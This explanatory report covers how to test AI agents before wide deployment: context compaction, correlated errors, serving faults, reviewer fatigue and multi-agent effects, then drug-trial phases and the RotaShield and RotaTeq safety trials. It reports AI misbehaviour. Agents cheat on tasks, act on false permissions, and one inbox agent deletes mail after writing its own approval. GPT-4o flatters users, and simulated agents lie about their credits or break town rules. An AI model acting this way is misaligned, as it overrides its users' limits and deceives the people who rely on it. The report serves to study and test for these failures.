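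Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These differences may explain part of the rise in omissions between the first summary and the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only about five compactions per run even at the lowest trigger, so the later summaries came mostly from the two models that omitted more rules. The missing rules did not explain why agents started to cheat, because cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

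Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent can recover its progress by reading its own files. To see what happens when people give instructions along the way, they examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, dropping 6% of feature requests but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent should do or touch. Users will probably notice a missing feature, but they may not notice that the agent has stopped pausing for review.

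*CompAct-Bench* found that compaction did much more damage to the work itself. Chen and colleagues selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, then compacted the history into a summary partway through. The agents completed only 57% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some agents used up their actions repeating work that the summary had left out. Others stopped too early because the summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

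This test was harsher than normal use because each agent could take only as many further actions as the original successful run, which left little room to recover lost information. The agents in Salle and colleagues' study, by contrast, had hours to reread their files. Some tasks solved three times would have failed on a fourth attempt anyway. Together, the results suggest that compaction often slows an agent down, and makes it fail the task when it can't make up for what it lost.

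Estimates of how many rules survive also differ. In ConPACT's controlled tests, an average of 17% survived, compared with 81% of requirements in the real coding sessions. Results in the controlled tests ranged from 0%, for two methods that don't ask a language model for a summary, to 98%, for GPT-5.4-mini on research tasks with one set of summarising instructions. The researchers also inserted the same 15 rules into every history, so a rule about metric units could appear in a conversation that involved no measurements. Real rules are usually easier to connect with the task, but when Wang and colleagues tested 126 rules from real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. They used fairly small open models for that test, while the real sessions came from Claude Code. The true rate probably depends on an agent's model and harness, so the refund shop would have to measure the rate for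 its own agent.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also introduce errors. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open models office and coding tasks with an exact record of which actions they had permission to take. On tasks held back for testing, 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction that didn't exist, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained a false permission. In one case, a colleague had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

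False permissions were rare, but agents sometimes acted on them. Chu restarted agents four times from each of 30 summaries that contained one, and the agents took a forbidden action in 24 of the 120 runs. That fell to seven runs when neutral text replaced the false permission, and to none when the agents had the full history instead of a summary. However, Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. If the refund shop's manager approves a batch of payments and then changes her mind, the shop needs to check that the summary keeps both messages.

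### How to keep the rules

Asking for better summaries helps only a little. The summarising instructions for OpenAI's Codex, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), already list "constraints, or user preferences" among the things to include, as did those in Salle and colleagues' study. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every lasting rule, the share of rules kept in long chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, so most rules were still lost.

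Rule pinning is more reliable. The harness stores the rules outside the conversation and inserts them word for word after every compaction. In Chen's main test, pinning brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. By the rule of three, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.6%, even if all 189 sessions were independent. The agents completed 99% of permitted requests with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the context, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

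When a company knows its rules in advance, the harness can reread them from a file, or the developers can put them in the system message if the harness preserves it. Rules that users add as they work are harder to preserve because someone or something must first identify them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and add any lasting rule to a list, which the harness attached to each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, and the agent's model then chose the permitted answer 93% to 96% of the time. The small model was weakest on rules about actions, such as sending messages or running commands, and missed about 12% of them. A list like this must also drop a rule when the user lifts it, or the agent will keep asking for approval it already has.

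A model may still disobey a pinned rule. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100. In one session the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it, and in another it asked for confirmation while already deleting. Chen's sessions ended with a single action soon after the rule reappeared, whereas the inbox agent kept working for up to another 100,000 tokens. The extra work gave the agent more opportunities to break the rule and moved the rule further back in its context.

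Permissions enforced by software avoid this problem. The inbox agent could delete mail because its deletion tool worked without separate approval. If the tool had required the user to press a button first, a lost instruction would have led to blocked requests instead of missing emails. The refund shop could have its payment system hold all spring-sale refunds until the manager releases them. A stop button that cuts off the agent's access works the same way, and with one, Yue would not have had to run to her computer.

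However, software can enforce only what it can detect. It can block a payment, a folder or an email address, but it can't easily check whether an agent has considered a customer's explanation fairly. Of the rules that summaries lose most often, limits on what the agent may touch are usually easy to enforce in software, but instructions about how to work often aren't. Each approval also takes staff time, so it makes sense to reserve this protection for actions that are costly or hard to undo, and to pin the other rules.

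Larger context windows postpone compaction, and a run that ends before the window fills avoids it. But the model must then follow rules from much further back, and any compaction has more text to compress. On conversations with many tool calls, the best open summariser in ConPACT kept about 90% of rules from a 10,000-token history and 36% from a 100,000-token one. Compacting early and often may be no better. If each of ten compactions kept 90% of the remaining rules, about 35% would survive all ten. This estimate is rough because Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, and a rule already in a summary may be easier to keep.

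A larger window also makes the failure harder to find in a pilot, because fewer runs are long enough to trigger compaction.

### Forcing compaction in a pilot

The refund shop can test compaction without a 1,000-step run by lowering the trigger. At 1,000 tokens a step, a trigger of 10,000 tokens would compact a 20-step run about halfway through. This is a quick way to find out whether compaction works at all, but the test is too easy because summaries of short histories lose fewer rules. The shop should also test with the trigger it will use after release, filling the context with records of earlier cases until the harness compacts, much as Wang and colleagues did with their oversized inbox. A simulated payment system would keep mistakes from costing money.

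Each test needs a rule that the agent would otherwise break. The shop could give the manager's spring-sale instruction at the start, let the harness compact the history, and then present a spring-sale return that looks ready to pay. The shop should first try the same case without the rule, because if the agent never pays such returns anyway, its refusal after compaction doesn't show that compaction kept the rule.

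Saving the state of a run at the moment of compaction makes it possible to find the cause of a failure. Chu restarted agents from such saved states with different versions of the context, and the shop could use three:

- **The full history.** If the agent pays the refund even with this, it has overlooked a rule that was still there.
- **The summary alone.** If the agent pays only with this version, compaction is the likely cause.
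- **The summary with the rule put back.** If the agent still pays, pinning isn't enough, and the payment system should enforce the rule.

The shop should compact some runs early and others late, and compact some of them several times. *CompAct-Bench*, for example, compacted runs at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. The shop also needs many separate summaries, because summaries of the same history vary. Ten continuations from one summary show how the agent behaves with that summary, but almost nothing about how often new summaries will omit the rule.

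If the harness is supposed to reinsert the rules from a file, ordinary software can check that the text sent to the model after each compaction contains them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* includes this test, which doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The shop can run it after every change to the harness and fix any failure before paying for long runs.

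## What goes wrong only when many copies serve many users?

A company that deploys an agent widely runs many copies of one model on shared computers and databases, with too few people to check every action. Every copy can make the same mistake on the same day. The service that runs the model can fail for some users while working for others, reviewers can stop noticing errors, and copies can interfere with each other. A small pilot can trigger some of these failures if its designers plan for them, but others depend on events or people that no pilot includes.

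### When every copy makes the same mistake

If the refund agent misreads a price once in 10,000 runs, it pays about three wrong refunds a day after release, or 1,200 a year. If the errors are independent, the shop will rarely see more than ten in a day. But if they come from one shared fault, such as a supplier's new price format that every copy misreads, all 1,200 could happen in one afternoon. The yearly total would be the same, but the shop would have no time to notice the problem and stop it.

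Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why adding agents doesn't average such errors away. If each of N agents makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same because it comes from the same kind of correlation that made 500 clustered runs count as 46. To measure it, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for an average of many. Averaging even an unlimited number of agents would therefore make the typical deviation only about 30% smaller.

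Copies of the same model make even more similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Averaging the answers from 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the copies had been as likely to guess too high as too low on each question.

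In this experiment, the copies' answers to any given question varied independently around the same wrong value, so the question itself triggered the shared error, not influence between copies. Three rounds of discussion between copies removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error almost unchanged. If five copies of the refund agent agree that a receipt is genuine, that is therefore little more evidence than one copy's judgment.

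Mixing models reduces shared errors somewhat. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on quiz questions about common misconceptions, the error correlation was 0.68 between copies of a model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies to hardly more. Training a model on people's preferences between answers, a standard step in making a chat model, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one case.

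More accurate models can be more likely to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although three different companies developed them.

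*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard for all of them. This affects how we explain the correlation, but the shop loses the same amount of money whether its copies share a quirk or the forgery is very good. A bigger weakness is that these studies measure how models, many of them small, answer questions, and don't show how often copies of a working agent fail together.

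The shop can measure part of this in a small trial by running each test case many times. If the agent accepts a forged receipt in nine runs out of ten, nearly every copy will accept it, and a fraudster who discovers this can use it repeatedly. If the agent accepts it in one run out of ten, the losses will be more spread out. But repeating the test cases can't reveal a trigger that is missing from all of them, such as next year's price format.

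### An update that users preferred

In April 2025, an OpenAI update spread the same fault to ChatGPT's users within about two days. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model, sycophantic, so it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong or planning something harmful. Because the fault was in what a chat model wrote, the case is evidence about testing and release, not about agents' actions.

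*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what OpenAI knew before it released the update. The new model did well in automated tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's researchers were already studying sycophancy, but none of the tests that decided a release measured it. The only evidence against the update was therefore the testers' impressions. OpenAI released it, and later called this the wrong decision.

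A larger user test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The A/B tests also depended on what users liked, and people often like being agreed with. Testing 100 times as many users would have made the result more precise but just as misleading. A small test could have found the fault if it had checked whether the model agreed with false statements.

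Wide use exposed the flattery quickly, but only after the update had reached everyone. Users posted examples of it, and OpenAI's own monitoring also showed that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began to withdraw the update the next day.

The refund shop could make the same mistake by judging its pilot on customer satisfaction, because an agent that approves every request would get excellent ratings.

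### Faults in the service behind the model

Some users can also get worse responses even when the model itself hasn't changed. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults that degraded responses from Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. In one, starting on August 5, the routing system sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31 (also reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

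About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation usually went to the same wrong server. If an agent made one request per step and the system routed each request independently, a 16% misrouting rate would affect 97% of 20-step runs, mostly for a few steps each. With sticky routing, the same rate would affect far fewer runs, but many of the steps in each.

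The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. Whether it appeared depended on things like how many requests a server processed together and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The faults are therefore evidence that the systems that serve many users can fail, but not that models get worse under heavy load. McAllister gives the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers became, so the damage is hard to judge.

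A customer's pilot could easily have missed these faults. A pilot in July would have finished before the first one began. A pilot that used Claude through Google's cloud service would have had fewer than four requests in a million misrouted, and on Amazon's service the share peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints seemed to contradict one another because each fault had different symptoms, but Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) says detailed user reports helped isolate the faults. The company has since begun running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

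Something similar happened to Claude Code the following spring, again without any change to the model's weights. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated product changes that affected different groups of users at different times.

Failures caused by heavy load are easier to test for in advance. Suppose the shop's payment system confirms a refund within a second when ten copies are using it but takes a minute when 230 are. An agent that receives no confirmation may conclude that the payment failed and send the refund again. The shop can catch this problem by running 230 copies at once against a simulated payment system with realistic delays. But a load test won't reveal a fault that the shop's model supplier introduces next month, so the shop has to keep testing after release.

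### Why reviewers catch less

After release, the shop would need about 350 full-time employees to review all 20 million monthly steps. Its ten testers, reviewing full-time, could check about 580,000 of them, or 3%. Checking only the final payment decision in each run, at ten seconds each, would take about 17 people.

These estimates assume that a reviewer who looks at a mistake will notice it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request during a coding session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

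Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than they otherwise would. But in normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which gives little evidence that they read them closely. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones, though they may just disagree with plans more often.

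If refund reviewers behave in the same way, even a pilot with full review is less informative than it looks. The testers caught only one dangerous command in 20 after approving 50 steps, and each of the ten employees approves about 1,000. If the agent tried to pay 20 wrong refunds during the pilot and reviewers stopped 5% of them, the shop would count one rejected payment.

Users' habits also change over months. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do. But everyone Anthropic studied had joined within the previous five months, so anyone who had already reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the difference may just come from people adjusting their settings.

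People may intervene less because an agent has improved. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the drop in interventions alone can't show whether people were also missing more of the agent's mistakes.

The shop can test its reviewers by planting wrong refunds among the real requests and counting how many they stop. It should run the test at the pace and volume it expects after release, and use software to block payment of any planted refund they approve. It can also remove review from a random half of its simulated runs to see what the agent does without correction. A short pilot can't show how carefully the same people will check requests after six months without a serious error.

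### When agents affect one another

Increasing the number of copies of an agent from 10 to 230 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 26,335. Most pairs never touch the same order, but a customer who writes by both email and chat may reach two copies at once. If both see that the customer hasn't been refunded for a return, both may issue the refund. This can't happen in a pilot where each tester works with separate orders.

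Ordinary software already fails in this way, without any AI. In October 2025, an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lasted 14.5 hours. According to Amazon's account, quoted in Willison (2025), an automated process applied one plan, then deleted another because it was much older. The older plan was still in use, so deleting it removed all the internet addresses for a regional service. Taken by itself, the process's cleanup of old plans was sensible.

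AI agents can also change how other agents behave. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where agents could talk, trade, vote on laws and use over 120 tools. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the tools made all three possible. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. They ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

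| Model | Rule-breaking actions in its own town | Rule-breaking actions in the mixed town | Survivors in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. Grok's rate fell sharply, which fits this, but Grok's own town died out within four days, so the two rates cover different periods. The rise in Claude's rate amounts to three actions out of 8,168. Individual agents also varied. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, one broke the rules 114 times, another 102 times and the third three times.

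The Claude town had more confirmed deception than any other town. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had run out of credits and needed some when the town's records showed it still had credits to spend. A test that counted only forbidden actions would have given the town a perfect score because it had no violence, theft or arson.

The figures come from one representative run of each town, although repeated runs had similar overall outcomes. The experiment used cheaper models and never varied the number of agents. It is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can behave differently depending on the other agents around it, but it doesn't show that problems increase with the number of copies.

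Ross and colleagues came closer to testing this in a simulated financial market. They started with traders who bought and sold at random and gradually replaced them with AI models until all the traders were models. With ordinary market commentary, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than the random traders did. But when every model received the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, the price moved further from the true value as the share of models rose. With only models trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

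The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily they follow text in their context. Each condition had only three runs, and the researchers changed the share of AI traders but not the total number. Still, the experiment shows how a pilot could underestimate the damage. Testing one trader could show that false commentary misleads it, but one trader would barely move the price, so the test would show little about the loss when all the traders trade the same way.

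The refund shop can look for interactions between copies by giving several of them the same order, the same stock records and the same false message from a supplier. This simulation costs little to run, but it includes only the agents and situations that the shop thought of. If customers start sending their own agents to argue for refunds, and those agents learn from one another which arguments work, the shop will first see the result in its live traffic.

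## How do drug trials build up evidence in stages, and what do they still miss?

Before a drug goes on sale, its developer usually tests it in three phases, first on a few dozen people, then on a few hundred, and finally on up to several thousand. Together the phases find most common harms, but they usually miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, because of a harm about that rare. The trial of a later vaccine shows how much work it takes to look for such a harm before approval.

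### What each phase asks

US regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, give each phase of a drug trial a different purpose. Phase I studies how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. It must also yield enough information to design a sound phase II. Phase II tests whether the drug works in patients with the disease and looks for common short-term side effects. Phase III collects the further evidence needed to weigh benefits against harms and to tell doctors how to use the drug.

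| Phase | Typical number of people | Typical length | Harm rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 80 | several months | above about 4%, with 80 people |
| II | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | above 1%, with 300 people |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | above 0.1%, with 3,000 people |

The last column applies the rule of three and assumes that everyone received the drug. If half of the 3,000 people in a phase III trial receive a placebo, seeing no cases of a side effect among the 1,500 who receive the drug rules out only rates above 0.2%.

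The lengths come from *Step 3*, a guide from the FDA, the US drug regulator. The guide also estimates that about 70% of drugs in phase I pass it, compared with 33% in phase II and 25% to 30% in phase III. Multiplying these shares suggests that 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter phase I pass all three phases. Most failures therefore happen before thousands of people have taken the drug.

### Raising the dose

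Within phase I, researchers usually raise the dose in steps. *A phase 1b, multicentre, dose escalation, safety and pharmacokinetics study of tilvestamab* describes a typical procedure. The trial tested an antibody for ovarian cancer at doses of 1, 3 and 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. At each dose, one "sentinel" patient received the drug first. If no safety concern appeared during a wait of up to 48 hours, three more patients joined. A committee then reviewed all four patients' first 28-day treatment cycle before anyone received the next higher dose. Once all three groups were full, the committee could add up to 12 patients at the doses it chose.

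The sentinel limits how many people a fast reaction can harm. In a 2006 trial, the first dose of an antibody called TGN1412 set off a dangerous immune reaction in the healthy volunteers who received it. Ten years later, a healthy volunteer died in a French trial of BIA 10-2474, although researchers had already tested other drugs of the same type in people. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, wrote its guideline on first trials in humans after the 2006 accident and revised it after the 2016 death, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

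Many trials also set a stopping boundary, a count of harmful events at which the trial halts. In *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and immunogenicity of an anti-SARS-CoV-2 monoclonal antibody HFB30132A*, one such rule barred raising the dose from 1,000 to 2,000 milligrams if two or more people had a severe reaction that was probably due to the drug. Infusion reactions that doctors could manage by treating the symptoms did not count.

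These precautions work for harms that are common, fast and more likely at higher doses. Four patients without a reaction are weak evidence about other kinds of harm. Even if a harm affected half of all patients, no one in a group of four would have it about 6% of the time.

### Who is missing from trials

Trials often leave out the patients who are most likely to be harmed. *Participation of Older Adults in Clinical Trials for New Drug Applications* (Lau, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared the ages of about 230,000 people in 166 trials with the ages of Americans who had the same conditions. People aged 75 or over made up 42.8% of patients with the most common type of lung cancer, but only 7.3% of trial participants. For heart failure and type 2 diabetes, the oldest patients' share of trial participants was also a fifth or less of their share of all patients. People between 60 and 75 were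 reasonably well represented.

Some trials set an upper age limit. *An Update on Medication Use in Older Adults* cites a study that found arbitrary limits in a third of the phase III trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Others exclude older people indirectly, by rejecting patients who have other illnesses or take other drugs. In *Eligibility criteria in clinical trials in breast cancer*, 77% of trials strictly excluded patients with at least one other kind of illness, most often of the liver or heart. Among phase III trials, whose results are supposed to guide ordinary treatment, the share was still 68%.

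Many trials also exclude pregnant people. *Do pregnant people have opportunities to participate in clinical trials?* surveyed researchers running publicly funded British trials, and safety was the main reason they gave for not including pregnant people in the whole of a trial. Exclusion protects pregnant people during the trial but leaves their doctors with little evidence afterwards. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in 2025 that an international guideline on including pregnant and breastfeeding people in trials had reached public consultation.

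It makes sense to exclude frail patients from an early trial because they face a higher risk and their other illnesses make it harder to tell what the drug did. But a larger trial with the same exclusions provides no direct evidence about them, just as more runs by the refund shop's employees would reveal little about how the agent treats fraudsters. To get that evidence, the trial has to include frail patients. Lau and colleagues point out that a large trial can still yield useful evidence about an under-represented group if it includes enough people from that group.

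### How many patients a long-term drug needs

A drug for high blood pressure may harm people only after months of use, so the number of patients isn't enough to describe its testing. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out an international standard for drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten their lives. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common rules. The guideline expects:

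- about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, including those who took it briefly
- 300 to 600 to have taken it for six months
- at least 100 to have taken it for a year.

Fewer patients are needed for longer treatment periods because the evidence available to the ICH suggested that most side effects first appear within a few months. The six-month group is large enough to reveal delayed harms that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious side effect, the ICH considers that reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is at most 3%, in line with the rule of three. A drug that seriously harms one long-term user in 50 could therefore still meet the standard.

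Harms that appear quickly could show up in any of the 1,500 people. A trial programme of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 500, a 78% chance for one in 1,000, and only a 14% chance for one in 10,000. One case may not be enough to recognise the harm, especially if the same illness also occurs without the drug. Under the guideline, trials aren't expected to characterise harms rarer than about one in 1,000.

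Developers need to test a drug in a larger group than usual if a similar drug has caused a particular serious harm, if animal studies suggest that harms will develop late, or if the benefit is small. The benefit may be small for preventive treatments given to healthy people, since only a few of them would otherwise have become ill.

The ICH has not revised these numbers since the guideline came into use in 1995, according to Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*. EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page lists that version as current, and the Swiss regulator's report on the ICH's June assembly, Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), mentions no revision.

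Bouwman and colleagues examined 498 new medicines that the EU approved from 2011 to 2023. The median number of people who had taken the drug before approval was 333 for rare-disease drugs and 1,787 for the others. Across all new medicines, the median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017. If 900 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 300 for the rate of that side effect.

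Among 154 drugs for long-term use against more common diseases, 54% demonstrably met the six-month standard and 73% the one-year standard. The six-month figure is lower partly because of poor reporting. The researchers could find no six-month patient count for 57 of the drugs, and of the 97 with a count, 86% had at least 300 patients treated for that long. An earlier study, *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, found that about 80% of new long-term drugs met the minimum requirements, so it isn't clear that compliance has fallen. Only one of the 101 long-term drugs for rare diseases demonstrably met the six-month standard, though some of these diseases may have too few patients to meet it.

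### How often harms emerge later

Regulators announce an important safety problem for about a third of new drugs after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted three kinds of event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a US drug label), and a safety communication, in which the FDA alerts the public to a risk. By February 2017, 71 of the products (32%) had at least one event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

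Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals. In most cases, the FDA learned something that changed how doctors should use a drug but did not justify withdrawing it. The researchers' explanation, as reported by the medical news site MDedge, is that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

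Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants for serious conditions based on an early marker of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) looked at 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them (69%) had since been subject to a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years.

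The 69% and 32% are not comparable, because Mooghali and colleagues also counted additions to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" section of a label. Those affected 33 of the 52 drugs. Only six had a new boxed warning, four a safety communication and two a safety withdrawal, so at most 12 drugs (23%) had an event that Downing and colleagues would have counted. The cancer drugs also had fewer years for problems to emerge, and the study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to the faster route.

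The number of harms found also depends on how hard people look for them. Among the cancer drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 of 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of 39 among the rest. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance may help find harms, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses of the drugs it was already concerned about.

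### The withdrawal of RotaShield

Rotavirus killed about 400,000 children a year before vaccines became widely available, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines* (O'Ryan, 2017). In 1998, Wyeth's RotaShield became the first rotavirus vaccine to reach the US market. In trials it had prevented 70% to 90% of severe cases.

A few vaccinated infants in those trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The condition can be fatal without prompt treatment, but it also occurs in unvaccinated infants, and there were too few cases to tell whether the vaccine had caused any. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) explains that the trials were not designed to assess this risk. The vaccine's leaflet still listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and officials set up a way to search for it in the US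 database of spontaneous reports, which doctors, parents and others send in outside any study.

Less than a year after the vaccine was introduced, the database held 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, and US health authorities suspended use of the vaccine. A national study then compared infants who had had intussusception with similar infants who had not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose (95% confidence interval about 10 to 49). Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

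Intussusception is so rare that a 22-fold increase amounted to about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. O'Ryan gives a range from one in 4,670 to one in 9,474. Most new vaccines go through trials with 5,000 to 10,000 people. If 10,000 infants had received RotaShield in a trial, researchers could have expected one extra case, with a 37% chance of seeing no extra cases. They could also have expected one or two cases unrelated to the vaccine.

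Many public health experts wanted further studies of RotaShield in developing countries, where rotavirus killed far more children, but the US withdrawal made some of those countries reluctant to test the vaccine. No new rotavirus vaccine reached the US market until 2006.

### The design of REST

When the problem with RotaShield emerged, the drug company Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in phase II. Merck needed to show that RotaTeq did not carry a similar risk. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, describe the resulting Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST) in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008). It ran for four years at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Infants received the vaccine or a placebo at random, and neither their families nor the staff treating them knew which.

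Heyse and colleagues began with the background rate, which is how often intussusception happens anyway. They assumed 50 cases per 100,000 infants followed for a year. Each infant would receive three doses, and they planned for 102 days of risk: 30 after each of the first two doses and 42 after the third. For 60,000 infants, the expected number of cases was therefore:

60,000 × (102/365) × (50/100,000) ≈ 8

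If the vaccine was harmless, about four of those cases should occur in each group. The infants received their first dose when they were 6 to 12 weeks old, before intussusception becomes more common, so that a cluster of cases would stand out.

An independent safety board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to as soon as it came in, and compared the totals with two stopping boundaries. One boundary covered the 42 days after any dose. If the vaccine is harmless, each case is equally likely to occur in either group, so five cases would all fall in the vaccine group about 3% of the time, and six about 1.6%. The boundary used the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval, which corresponds to 2.5%, so six vaccine cases with no placebo cases would have reached it, but five would not.

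The other boundary was for harm in the first week after a dose, when most of the RotaShield cases had occurred. It compared vaccine cases within seven days of a dose with placebo cases within 42 days. If the vaccine were harmless, only about 17% of these cases would be expected in the vaccine group, because its three one-week periods total 21 days, compared with 102 days for the placebo group. By the same calculation, three vaccine cases within seven days of a dose and no placebo cases within 42 days would have reached the boundary. The board also used its clinical judgement.

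To succeed, the trial also had to finish with enough evidence of safety. It measured safety by relative risk, the rate of intussusception in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the placebo group. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio could be no higher than 10. With eight cases, four in each group would meet this limit, but five in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group would not. If 60,000 infants did not provide enough evidence, Merck would add groups of 10,000, up to a maximum of 100,000 infants.

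A limit of 10 is loose. At REST's background rate, a tenfold risk would mean about one extra case per 800 vaccinated infants, far more than RotaShield caused. Heyse and colleagues chose this limit because they expected so few cases that a much tighter one would have been hard to meet. The stopping boundaries therefore provided most of the protection against a harm like RotaShield's.

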